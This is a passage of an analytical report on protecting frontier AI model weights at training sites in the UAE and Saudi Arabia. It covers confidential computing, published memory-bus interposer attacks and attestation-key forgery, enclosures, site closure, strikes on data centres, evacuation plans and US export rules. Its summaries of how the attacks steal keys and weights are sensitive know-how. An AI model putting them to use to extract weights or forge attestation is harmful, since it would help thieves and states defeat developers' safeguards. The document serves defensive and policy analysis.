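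Training exposes CPU memory more than inference does. An inference server loads the weights once at startup and then keeps them in the GPUs. A training cluster saves checkpoints repeatedly, and each one, including the optimizer state, usually passes through CPU memory on its way to the drives.

### What Blackwell and Vera Rubin cover

Nvidia has widened the protected area, usually called a trusted execution environment, with each generation. In the basic mode for the H100 generation, a confidential virtual machine could use one GPU, according to Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*. A large model needs far more. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink lets a group of GPUs work inside one protected area. Vera Rubin, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, extends the area to a whole rack, and Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. VentureBeat reported that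 Vera Rubin encrypts every connection among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. By August 2026 Nvidia was advertising the racks as "now in full production".

The GB300 racks ordered for the first phase of Stargate UAE are a generation older and may not support the sequence above. They combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace, Nvidia's own Arm-based CPU, but the instructions that accompany Nvidia's release notes are for Intel and AMD processors. Grace's cores appear to lack Arm's feature for running confidential virtual machines, so the rack would have no such machine to start and no CPU report to check. Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin is the first to protect a whole rack also suggests that GB300 racks can't run the sequence. If they can't, OpenAI would have to wait for newer racks in Abu Dhabi or use different servers for its most sensitive work.

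Even a Vera Rubin rack protects only what happens inside it. The developer would have to encrypt the traffic between racks separately and release the keys only to racks that had passed attestation.

Customers have been slow to use what exists. Jain and colleagues write that most inference runs without confidential computing, partly because it adds delay.

### Physical attacks and the chipmakers' small print

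Intel, AMD and Nvidia all exclude physical attacks from what they promise, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). They promise to protect data from someone who has taken over the server's operating system, but not from someone who opens the case. This is reasonable in Virginia, where a developer can hire its own guards and call the police. In Abu Dhabi, the host state can get to the machines, so physical attacks are the ones the developer most needs to stop.

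Three university projects in 2025 showed how little such an attacker needs. In each, researchers put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory module and its slot. Two, WireTap and TEE.fail, came from largely the same group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The third, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham.

Their shared target was a shortcut in the way server CPUs encrypt main memory. The CPU combines a secret key, the data and the address at which it stores the data:

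ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

This formula has no input that changes with every write, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the ciphertext but can see when it repeats. If a program uses a secret to choose from a short list of known values, the eavesdropper can work out which value it chose and so learn the secret bit by bit.

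Intel's earlier version for personal computers prevented this by adding to the encryption a value that changed on every write. However, it could protect at most 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted its servers to protect up to a terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

Before TEE.fail, published estimates put the cost of equipment for watching a server's memory at around $170,000. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, priced the interposers in WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven said its own cost less than €50. The WireTap team obtained its key in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. In the table, SGX is Intel's older system for protecting single programs, while TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of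 server memory.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Chipmakers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | The key an Intel server uses for attestation | Intel: outside the promised protection |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to protected Intel memory; a way round attestation | Intel: outside the promised protection, but an integrity setting on newer chips helps |
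| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Intel: position unchanged. AMD: no fix planned |

TEE.fail matters most for new data centres because they use DDR5. The attack also affects Nvidia's GPUs, although the researchers never opened one. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to sign false reports, then presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. Their software passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection.

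A host state could use the same weakness to obtain weights without reading them from memory. With one stolen attestation key, it could make an unprotected computer look like a genuine, fully updated server, and the developer's key server might then send that computer the key to the checkpoint. The theft would leave no trace on the training cluster. A watcher would target keys rather than the weights themselves because it would see almost no repeats to learn from in the encrypted weights. The CPU encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight two-byte weights, and the same eight values almost never recur at the same address.

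Battering RAM's interposer instead redirects the CPU's requests so that two addresses lead to the same memory, which let the researchers write data as well as read it. Someone who can change protected memory could alter a training run's code after the developer has checked its fingerprint. Intel and AMD had already responded to an earlier attack of this type, BadRAM, with software that looks for such duplicate addresses when the server starts, but Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during that check.

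TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. At a site run by OpenAI and Oracle, the American companies have that control, so the host would have to take a server away or restart it with different software before it could use the interposer. At Humain's own sites, the Saudi state would have both physical access and administrator access to the servers.

The researchers also needed to watch only part of the memory. Intel's protections require at least eight memory modules, and the TEE.fail equipment could observe only one channel out of sixteen, so the researchers arranged for the data they wanted to appear on that channel. An intelligence service could afford better equipment than the second-hand parts these university researchers bought, but would have little reason to buy it.

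### Repairs and new attacks in 2026

The chipmakers have not fixed this weakness, and they probably can't fix it in existing chips. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, could not alter the memory encryption. Intel did not assign WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public register of security flaws, because it had written in 2021 that its server encryption gave limited protection against people with physical access. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) confirmed that the problem extended to its Xeon 6 processors but did not change its position. AMD gave no technical advice in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations.

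Intel's integrity setting detects some changes to memory, which helps against Battering RAM, but it does not stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic. A full fix would require new processors with a different memory encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for them is unrealistic, since Intel abandoned the stronger design used in its consumer processors partly because it was slow.

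Researchers have therefore turned to checking where a server is and who looks after it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to confirm that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular data centre. *TEE Anchor* adds an endorsement from the organisation responsible for the hardware. Intel notes that platform owners can identify their own machines during attestation. Some blockchain services, which accept computers from strangers, have started to adopt similar checks.

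Checks in which an organisation vouches for a server and confirms its location make good sense for services worried about an unknown person with a server in a garage. They are circular for a developer in Abu Dhabi, because the organisation vouching for the server would be Khazna or G42, and the location it confirmed would be the one the developer is worried about.

A developer could get more protection by recording the identity of each server at the factory, releasing keys only to servers on that list, and removing any server that leaves the hall. The host would then have to attack a listed server instead of using any Intel server bought on the open market. Nobody can fit an interposer to a running server without interrupting it, so the developer could also refuse keys to any machine that had gone offline until trusted staff had opened and inspected it. A cluster of 100,000 chips is expected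 to have about 37 hardware faults a day, which is a manageable number of inspections. The method fails if the host attacks a server in customs, before the inspectors first see it, or keeps the inspectors out.

Other researchers have found attacks that need no interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's 2021 Milan processors that recovered the root secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. A chip cannot change this secret, and whoever holds it can sign reports for a fully updated chip, so the usual advice to install the latest software does not help. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security specialist's blog, lists two more attacks from the past year. One, TDXRay, reconstructed users' prompts to a language model from inside an encrypted Intel virtual machine. The other extracted a master key for SGX from the chip's hardware.

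These researchers tested only Intel and AMD CPUs, so their results don't show whether Vera, the Nvidia CPU in the newest racks, encrypts memory in the same repetitive way. Vera's memory is on removable modules, so a host could at least get to it.

### Why GPU memory is harder to reach

A GPU's memory chips sit a few millimetres from the processor, inside the same sealed package, and connect to it through thousands of microscopic connections, so there is no slot for an interposer. None of the three 2025 attacks read data from a GPU's memory.

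Jain and colleagues argue that someone with physical access could still recover the weights from GPU memory by probing the hardware or bypassing the firmware that controls access. The lack of encryption does make this possible, but it would be much harder than WireTap. An attacker would have to open the package while the chip was running, or cool it and work very fast, because the memory soon loses its contents without power. A well-equipped state laboratory might manage it with practice, but would ruin some very expensive chips in the process.

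It would also have to do so many times. One GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the 12 TB of weights and optimizer state in the trillion-parameter example would fill at least

12,000 ÷ 288 = 41.7, or 42 chips.

Storing the finished weights alone would take seven chips. In a real training run, the developer spreads the weights across more chips, so each stolen chip would hold a smaller piece.

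The connections around a GPU are easier targets, and confidential computing does help protect them. Jain and colleagues cite two earlier projects. In Hermes, researchers rebuilt neural networks exactly by recording the traffic between a CPU and a GPU. In TunnelS, researchers altered the driver software to extract the contents of the GPU's memory during idle moments, without interrupting the model. Encrypting the link stops the first attack, because a technician who records the traffic gets only ciphertext. Access controls on GPU memory aim to stop the second.

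The CPU is the weak point because it determines whether the GPU's protections apply to the right machine. A host that can forge the CPU's attestation report can have the model weights sent to a GPU running in ordinary mode and read them there without laboratory equipment.

### Enclosures that erase their secrets

Banks have long had stronger protection for small secrets such as encryption keys. A hardware security module is a device that stores keys and uses them on request without ever revealing them. Level 4, the highest level of the US government's standard for these devices, requires a shell that detects any attempt to get in and immediately erases the keys. In 1998, IBM's 4758, a card about the size of a paperback, became the first to reach that level, and banks and governments have used such cards ever since.

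The casing of the IBM 4758 card held up better than its software. In 2001, Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton showed that an insider with the right permissions could extract a bank's keys without opening the card, by sending it legitimate commands in an unexpected order.

Nobody sells an enclosure like this for an AI rack. The IBM card gives off a few watts of heat and a GB300 rack about 140,000, so the rack's enclosure would have to let coolant through without leaving a gap for a probe. In 2021 Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann published a design that might scale better. It spins the sensing mesh around the contents at high speed, so that an intruder cannot tamper with the mesh but air can still pass through. Their prototype protects only a small circuit.

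An enclosure would protect training as well as inference, since its protection doesn't depend on what the chips inside are doing. False alarms would matter more in training. If each of 1,390 racks wiped its keys by mistake once a year, false alarms alone would interrupt a run about four times a day. Repairs would be a worse problem, because each one would require opening the enclosure and then proving that the rack had not been tampered with before giving it keys again.

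Apple uses a milder version for inference. For Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs its larger AI models, it takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the case, turns on a tamper switch and checks the server again when it arrives. Customers' phones send requests only to servers that Apple has certified this way. Apple can do this because it designs the chips and controls the supply chain from the factory to the rack. A developer renting Nvidia racks from G42 controls much less of the supply chain and trains on hardware that runs far hotter.

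### Modules that never let the weights out

A more ambitious idea is a sealed module that holds the weights and does the calculations on them, so that the weights never leave it in readable form. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked confidential computing fourth and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth among the most important areas of work in AI security, but neither was among the six most cost-effective. They drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Some of the research team work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI developers.

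According to Gekker and colleagues, engineers still have to design and build the module. No AI developer has announced using one.

Such a module would suit inference well because prompts and answers take up only a few bytes per word. Its designers could restrict its output to text at a slow, fixed rate and build that limit into the hardware, where a hacker or a dishonest administrator could not change it.

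Training is a poor fit for encrypted computing, for the same reason that bandwidth caps don't work between sites. Each module would have to encrypt everything it sends to other modules and accept data only from them. The cluster's security would then depend on every module resisting attack, because a host that extracted the keys from one could pose as a member of the group. The host would have many chances to try, since it could choose from thousands of modules and take one away by claiming it was broken.

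### Scrambling the memory

Jain and colleagues offer a program, CloakLM, that a developer could add to standard software now, without new hardware. AI software normally places a model's weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes a stolen copy of a GPU's memory easy to interpret. CloakLM shuffles the weights within and between layers and scatters them across the memory. It also limits traffic between the CPU and the GPU to slow anyone trying to extract data that way. In tests of a prototype, Llama and Qwen models ran at close to normal speed.

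CloakLM describes its aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The software must record where it moves each block of weights. With 2-megabyte blocks, a 2 TB model has a million blocks, and a list of their positions would take up about 2.5 megabytes. Anyone who obtained the list could put the model back together. CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system, drivers and firmware can be trusted, but a host state could alter the firmware before delivery.

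The prototype covers only inference. Jain and colleagues leave training to future work, partly because they assume that companies train on tightly controlled clusters and run inference on rented ones. That assumption would not hold at a training site in the Gulf, because the developer would be training in somebody else's building.

### What the protection costs in speed

The most encouraging performance figures are for inference. Researchers at Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, reported in 2024 that the H100's confidential mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent, and large models by almost nothing. Large models are slowed less because most of the delay comes from moving data in and out of the GPU, and they spend most of their time calculating. Jain and colleagues cite a higher added delay of about 10 to 20 per cent. The TEE.fail team defeated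 Phala's software, among other products.

Training involves much more traffic between chips. In 2025, Jonghyte Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California did the one detailed test, using data-parallel training on four confidential GPUs. Each step took eight times as long on average as without the protection, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case, because the GPUs had to encrypt and check every message they exchanged. Blackwell has hardware on each NVLink connection to do this work, and Nvidia says Blackwell runs nearly as fast with encryption as without. That claim covers GPUs that share a protected area, but not the network between racks.

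Nobody has published a measurement of confidential training on thousands of chips. Results from four GPUs are a poor guide to 100,000, because the share of time that chips spend communicating depends on how many there are and how the developer has divided the model. Even a small slowdown would be expensive. If encryption slowed training by 10 per cent, a 100-day run would take 110 days. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI expects to cost $7.6 billion, would then do the work of a site costing about $6.9 billion.

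## Power cuts, seizure and attack on a site

Encryption can stop a host government from reading a model, but not from shutting down the training site. The host can do that openly, without touching a server, and the developer would know within seconds. The chips lose the model's weights when the power stops, so a government that wanted to steal the model would keep the power on. A government that wanted concessions from the developer or from Washington might threaten to cut it.

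### Utilities, gates and visas

In Abu Dhabi, the same state-controlled companies supply power and water. Ewec (the Emirates Water and Electricity Company) buys the output of the power stations and desalination plants, and Taqa owns the companies that transmit and distribute both across the emirate. In August 2026 Greg Jasmin, Khazna's chief commercial officer, acknowledged that the campus depends on generation, transmission and distribution outside Khazna's buildings, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026).

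Generators would not help for long. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing 200 MW would need

200,000 kW × 0.25 litres = 50,000 litres an hour,

or 1.2 million litres a day. That is about 34 road tankers, and the host controls the road. A developer might back up only the cooling, storage and network, because a training run can stop and resume. If the chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE cost $7.6 billion with their buildings and last four years, each idle day wastes about $5.2 million.

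A water cut would stop a site that cools by evaporation soon after its tanks ran dry, but a site that passes its heat to the outside air through a closed loop could run for much longer. The UAE could cut a site's fibre links more easily, because the state owns large stakes in the country's two main carriers, e& and du.

A host that wanted to deny responsibility could make a deliberate power cut look like a fault. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in which attacks on power and cooling controls leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. The researchers have not yet tested the model with a numerical simulation, but the point about evidence applies especially to a host, whose engineers can also write the fault report.

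Refusing visas to technicians would disable a site slowly. At 37 hardware faults a day for 100,000 chips, and if each fault disabled a four-chip server until it was repaired, a site without technicians would lose about 148 chips a day, or 4.4 per cent of the cluster in a month. The host would gain more by offering its own technicians as replacements.

The host could seize the site under its emergency or expropriation powers. In Abu Dhabi, a dispute over the lease might be enough, because Khazna owns the halls and G42 probably owns the chips. Friendly governments also take control of foreign companies. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers ran short of parts, and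 the Dutch minister suspended the order in November.

The UAE would face a similar reply if it seized Stargate UAE. It would have a very large number of chips but depend on American companies for spare parts, software updates and the next generation of hardware. That dependence makes seizure unlikely while relations with Washington are good.

The host might also act under pressure from someone else. In October 2026 Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, told Gulf governments to give no "finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that aid attacks on Iran. According to EnterpriseAM, he threatened "enforcement" against governments that did. A government could disconnect an American tenant to avoid another round of missiles, even if it had no quarrel with the tenant.

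### Incirlik, July 2016

Turkey once did much of this to the United States military. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow the government. Some of the plotters' aircraft flew from Incirlik, a Turkish base in the south of the country that American forces were using to bomb the Islamic State group in Syria and Iraq.

At about 7:30 the next morning, Turkey cut the base's commercial power and closed the airspace above it, according to Business Insider's *50 H-bombs are 'waiting to be used or misused'*. WGBH (2017), a Boston public broadcaster, reported that Turkish forces sealed the base for several hours and let no flights leave. The power outage lasted eight days.

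The Americans at Incirlik coped with the power cut, but uncomfortably. In *Day or night, 39th SFS shield Incirlik* (Nieves Camacho, 2016), an airman from the security squadron described 40 to 50 people at a time lying down to cool off in the buildings that had generators. Guards manned every section around the clock, and the base had enough food and water throughout.

Turkish police also arrested the base's commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, and 11 other service members. Van had asked the Americans for asylum. They reportedly told him that Incirlik was Turkish soil and that they could do nothing for him, according to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016). Over the following days the police drove onto the base to make arrests, but they did not question American personnel or search American facilities.

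The United States reportedly stored up to 50 B61 nuclear bombs there. American nuclear bombs in Europe sit in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, with American guards. Each bomb has a lock called a permissive action link that stops anyone from arming it without a code, and too many wrong attempts disable the weapon. In July 2016 the Pentagon's spokesman would not discuss the bombs but said everything the United States controlled in Turkey was "safe and secure".

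These safeguards protected against theft by a small group and unauthorized use. They did not supply electricity or provide a way to get the bombs out of the country while Turkey kept the airspace closed. They also would not have held forever against the Turkish state, which could have surrounded the base, cut into the vaults and kept the nuclear material, even if it could never set off the original weapons.

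A developer's encrypted checkpoints resemble the bombs, because a thief can't use them without a code that only the owner has. Encryption doesn't protect a model in the same way during training, because the chips have to decrypt its weights to compute with them. A cluster in the middle of a run is therefore like a bomb with the code already entered. However, a developer can keep a spare copy of a model in Texas and erase the one in Abu Dhabi, if it can still reach the machines there.

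### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026).

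The response to a fire at one of Amazon's UAE sites shows how much control even a friendly host has. Firefighters shut off both the mains power and the generators while they put out the fire, and Amazon then had to wait for permission to switch the power back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Water used to fight the fires did further damage.

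Amazon builds each cloud region as at least three separate zones, so that one can fail without taking down the others. The zones are within 100 kilometres of each other, according to Fortune (2026). This separation protects against a fire or flood, but not against an attack by a country's air force. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the attacks damaged several sites at once and the usual backup arrangements failed.

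Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain cloud region again on 23 March. At the start of April an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations there, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). The whole region went offline that month. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the data centre's main infrastructure, but Amazon's status page did not confirm another strike, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

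On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still repairing the other two UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Customers who waited had few options, and the database company MongoDB warned in a notice, *Impaired Cluster Operations*, that it could no longer move, back up or restore anything running in Bahrain.

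Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most of Amazon's customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A developer that lost a training site could restore its files the same way, but it would struggle to find 100,000 spare AI chips to resume training.

In April the Revolutionary Guards released a video showing the location of Stargate UAE, which was still under construction, and threatened to hit it if the United States attacked Iran's power plants (Thubron, 2026, *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center*). The site was not hit. Khazna's Jasmin said that all the company's existing data centres in the UAE kept working during the conflict.

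### Smaller sites, some underground

The Emirati government began to reconsider the 5 GW campus soon after the first attacks. In September 2026 four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering putting some sites underground, and those holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision or what the changes would cost. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that the company was keeping the details under review.

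Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy but also harder to keep secret. If the 4 GW beyond Stargate UAE were split into 20 sites of 200 MW, each would need its own guards, entrances, repair staff and cables. A training run too big for one site would have to send its updates over Emirati fibre, but the draft SL5 Standard would not allow a live link between sites.

An underground site has fewer entrances, so a small team can watch everyone who comes in. But the host can close it by blocking one or two tunnels, and satellites cannot image the inside. A developer would find it even harder to check for hidden cables if the landlord had dug the rock around the hall.

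Reuters' sources expected some changes to the first phase to protect it from air attack. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under Iranian attack during the war. Three of the sources said the redesign includes electronic jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that hardening a data centre is possible but expensive.

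Private guards cannot operate missile batteries, so the host's armed forces would probably operate any that protect the site. The operator could still decide who enters the data halls, but it would lose much of its control over the ground around them. Soldiers would need access roads, housing, and a say over cameras, lighting and building work. In an alert, their commander could order the operator's staff into shelters, leaving the halls empty. After a hit, firefighters, bomb-disposal teams and investigators would have good reasons to enter every locked area.

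Military equipment would also weaken two of the developer's own defences. Radar and jammers emit radio signals that could hide a bug's transmissions, as Soviet television signals once did in Moscow. A jammer meant for drones might also block the developer's emergency satellite link.

### How a developer could get out

If OpenAI learned during a training run that Emirati troops were on their way to close the campus, its staff in the United States could abandon the site in four steps.

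1. **Revoke the keys.** The key server stops releasing the keys that unlock checkpoints. This protects everything on the drives, but machines that have already received keys still hold them.
2. **Halt the run.** The staff stop the job and cut power to the servers, which clears the weights and keys from memory within seconds or minutes.
3. **Wipe the storage.** Overwriting a 15 TB drive at 5 gigabytes a second takes 50 minutes. Many drives encrypt their own contents, so erasing the drive's internal key makes the data unreadable in seconds.
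4. **Resume elsewhere.** Another site loads the latest checkpoint that left the country and continues from there.

The last step depends on preparation, because a run confined to Abu Dhabi has to keep sending checkpoints abroad. The limit on outgoing traffic that slows theft also slows these copies. The table shows the effect for the 12 TB checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model. If the site sends one copy after another, the newest complete copy abroad can be two transfer times old when the site goes offline.

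| Outgoing speed | Time to send one checkpoint | Most work lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 16 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 10 Gb/s | 2 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 27 hours | 2.2 days |
| 10 Mb/s | 111 days | The whole of a 100-day run |

A developer that wanted a strict limit on lost work could fly encrypted drives out every day, which would leave about two days of work at risk. The couriers couldn't get out if the host closed the gates or the airport.

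### If the host moves first

All of these steps require a warning and a working connection. A host that wanted the model could leave the power on but cut the fibre first, so that no command from the United States would arrive. It could detain the engineers on site at the same time. Wiping drives after a prosecutor had demanded them would probably also be a crime in the UAE, and those engineers would be held responsible.

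A developer can prepare for this by having the key server give each machine permission to run for, say, ten minutes at a time. If no renewal arrived, software on the machine would erase its keys and stop. The encrypted checkpoints could stay on the drives, so after an innocent fault the site could get its keys back and lose only the work since its last save.

Network connections can fail by accident. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. A site with several separate routes would usually stay connected, and the renewal messages are small enough to send by satellite, so false alarms would probably be tolerable.

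Ten minutes is still long enough for a prepared attacker to copy the weights. At 400 Gb/s, a common speed inside AI clusters, copying 2 TB takes 40 seconds. The timer would stop soldiers who arrived with no plan, but not a technician who already had a device connected to readable data. It would also fail if the host had altered the machine's software or clock, if the host had obtained the keys earlier with a forged attestation report, or if someone had already copied the model.

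### What the other sites lose

Losing a site does much less damage to a training run spread over several countries, because another site usually has a full copy of the model. The amount of work lost depends on how the run is designed.

| Design | Work lost when one site drops out | What the remaining sites do |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies, updated at every step | The current step, about 5 seconds | Regroup and continue |
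| DiLoCo, merging every 500 steps | Up to 42 minutes of the missing site's work | Continue from their own copies |
| Layers divided between sites | Everything since a copy of the missing layers last left the site | Load those layers onto other chips before doing anything else |
| Reinforcement-learning data only | Unfinished attempts | Train on fewer attempts, or generate more at home |

Dividing the model's layers between domestic and foreign sites protects best against theft and worst against closure, because neither side has a working model without the other. The damage from a closure is limited if the foreign share is small. With a tenth of the layers abroad, a checkpoint of those layers is 1.2 TB and takes 16 minutes to send at 10 Gb/s, so the run would lose half an hour of progress at most.

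The missing computing power costs far more than the lost steps. If a site did a share f of the work and R days of training remained, the other sites would need about

R ÷ (1 − f)

days to finish. Take a run divided equally between the United States, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with 40 days to go. Losing the UAE would stretch those 40 days to 60, and losing both Gulf sites would stretch them to 120.

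A developer with two sites in the same region should plan for losing both. Iran struck the UAE and Bahrain within days of each other, and by October the Houthis, an Iranian-aligned movement in Yemen, had sharply increased their attacks on Saudi Arabia. In March, Amazon advised its customers to recover in other regions, "ideally in Europe". A developer choosing a second foreign site could likewise put it out of range of the missiles that threaten the first.

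## Security agreements and US export rules

American officials and companies have set security terms for Gulf sites through a private contract, agreements between governments, export licences and published rules. They wrote most of these terms to keep American chips away from China. A developer training a model in Abu Dhabi worries instead about whether the terms would stop the Emirati state from copying the model or penalise it for doing so.

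### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

Microsoft announced the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement in April 2024, along with its investment in G42. US and Emirati officials helped develop the terms, but the duties apply to the two companies. Microsoft says these duties cover cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and checks on customers' identity. Neither company has published the text, so outsiders can't tell whether G42 must keep its own engineers away from model weights, or what it must do if an Emirati prosecutor demands them.

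Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. It would not have to go through the Emirati courts, and it could pursue G42's assets in other countries. This remedy is real but awkward to use, because Microsoft owns part of G42 and is expanding into halls that Khazna builds. A heavy fine would reduce the value of Microsoft's investment and anger Khazna, its landlord.

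The agreement also does not bind the UAE's State Security Apparatus, which a developer has most reason to fear, and UAE law may override the promises G42 made to Microsoft. OpenAI is not a party to the agreement, so it would need its own contract with G42 to get similar protection at Stargate UAE.

### The May 2025 framework and the chip licences

The US and UAE governments announced a framework on technology cooperation in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. When it announced the campus, the Commerce Department said the two governments would jointly regulate access to the computing power and reserve it for large American cloud companies and approved providers. The UAE also promised to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to prevent diversion, the transfer of American technology to users Washington has not approved.

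The US-UAE framework is a political commitment between the two governments and is not legally binding. The public announcements describe no inspections or penalties. If the UAE broke its commitments, the main US response would be to stop approving chip exports.

Export licences carried more legal weight than the security agreements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had to approve every sale of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 it approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), enough for a data centre of about 100 MW in each country. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years.

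The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but American law keeps licence details confidential, so the exact conditions are unknown. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, mentions that some Emirati companies built compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion.

BIS enforces licence conditions, and a company that breaks them risks fines of up to twice the value of the sale, a ban on future exports and, for wilful breaches, prison sentences for those responsible. BIS also posts an export control officer to the UAE. An officer can count chips and read a visitor log, but would have little chance of discovering that someone had copied a file.

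Washington wanted investment as well as security in return. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. By July 2026, only a "first batch" had reached G42.

### Saudi Arabia's terms

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The White House presented it as a way to give the kingdom American systems while protecting the technology from "foreign influence". In context, that phrase almost certainly refers to China rather than the Saudi government. Like the Emirati framework, the partnership has no published inspection procedure or penalty.

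Humain's chips depend on licences because Saudi Arabia has received no general approval like the one the UAE obtained in July 2026. In November 2026 BIS formally restored the licence requirement for three groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, and Saudi Arabia belongs to one of them. The US government can therefore still attach security conditions to chips for Humain, but it has given up that power over chips for G42, at least until April 2027.

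US conditions would help a developer less at Humain's own sites, where a state-owned company would both own and run the machines. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same terms as the UAE.

### The rule of July 2026

US export regulations sort countries into groups, and a country's group affects which goods companies can ship there without a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July 2026. It removed the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and moved it into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies.

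Membership of A:5 normally allows companies to use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many military and dual-use goods. In the UAE, however, only recipients on a new list can use it. The same list determines who may receive advanced AI chips without a licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
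| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | No | – |
| Everyone else | No | No | – |

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list. A shipment to G42 for OpenAI and Oracle to use would qualify. A shipment to Khazna might not, because Khazna is not listed and the rule covers subsidiaries only for the American companies. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is not listed either.

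A company can ask BIS to add it. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, as well as the company's ability to follow the rules and its record of doing so.

The rule sets no requirements for guards, staff vetting, encryption or inspections at the sites that receive the chips. It does let the eight American companies import security equipment for a site, such as thermal imaging cameras, without a licence.

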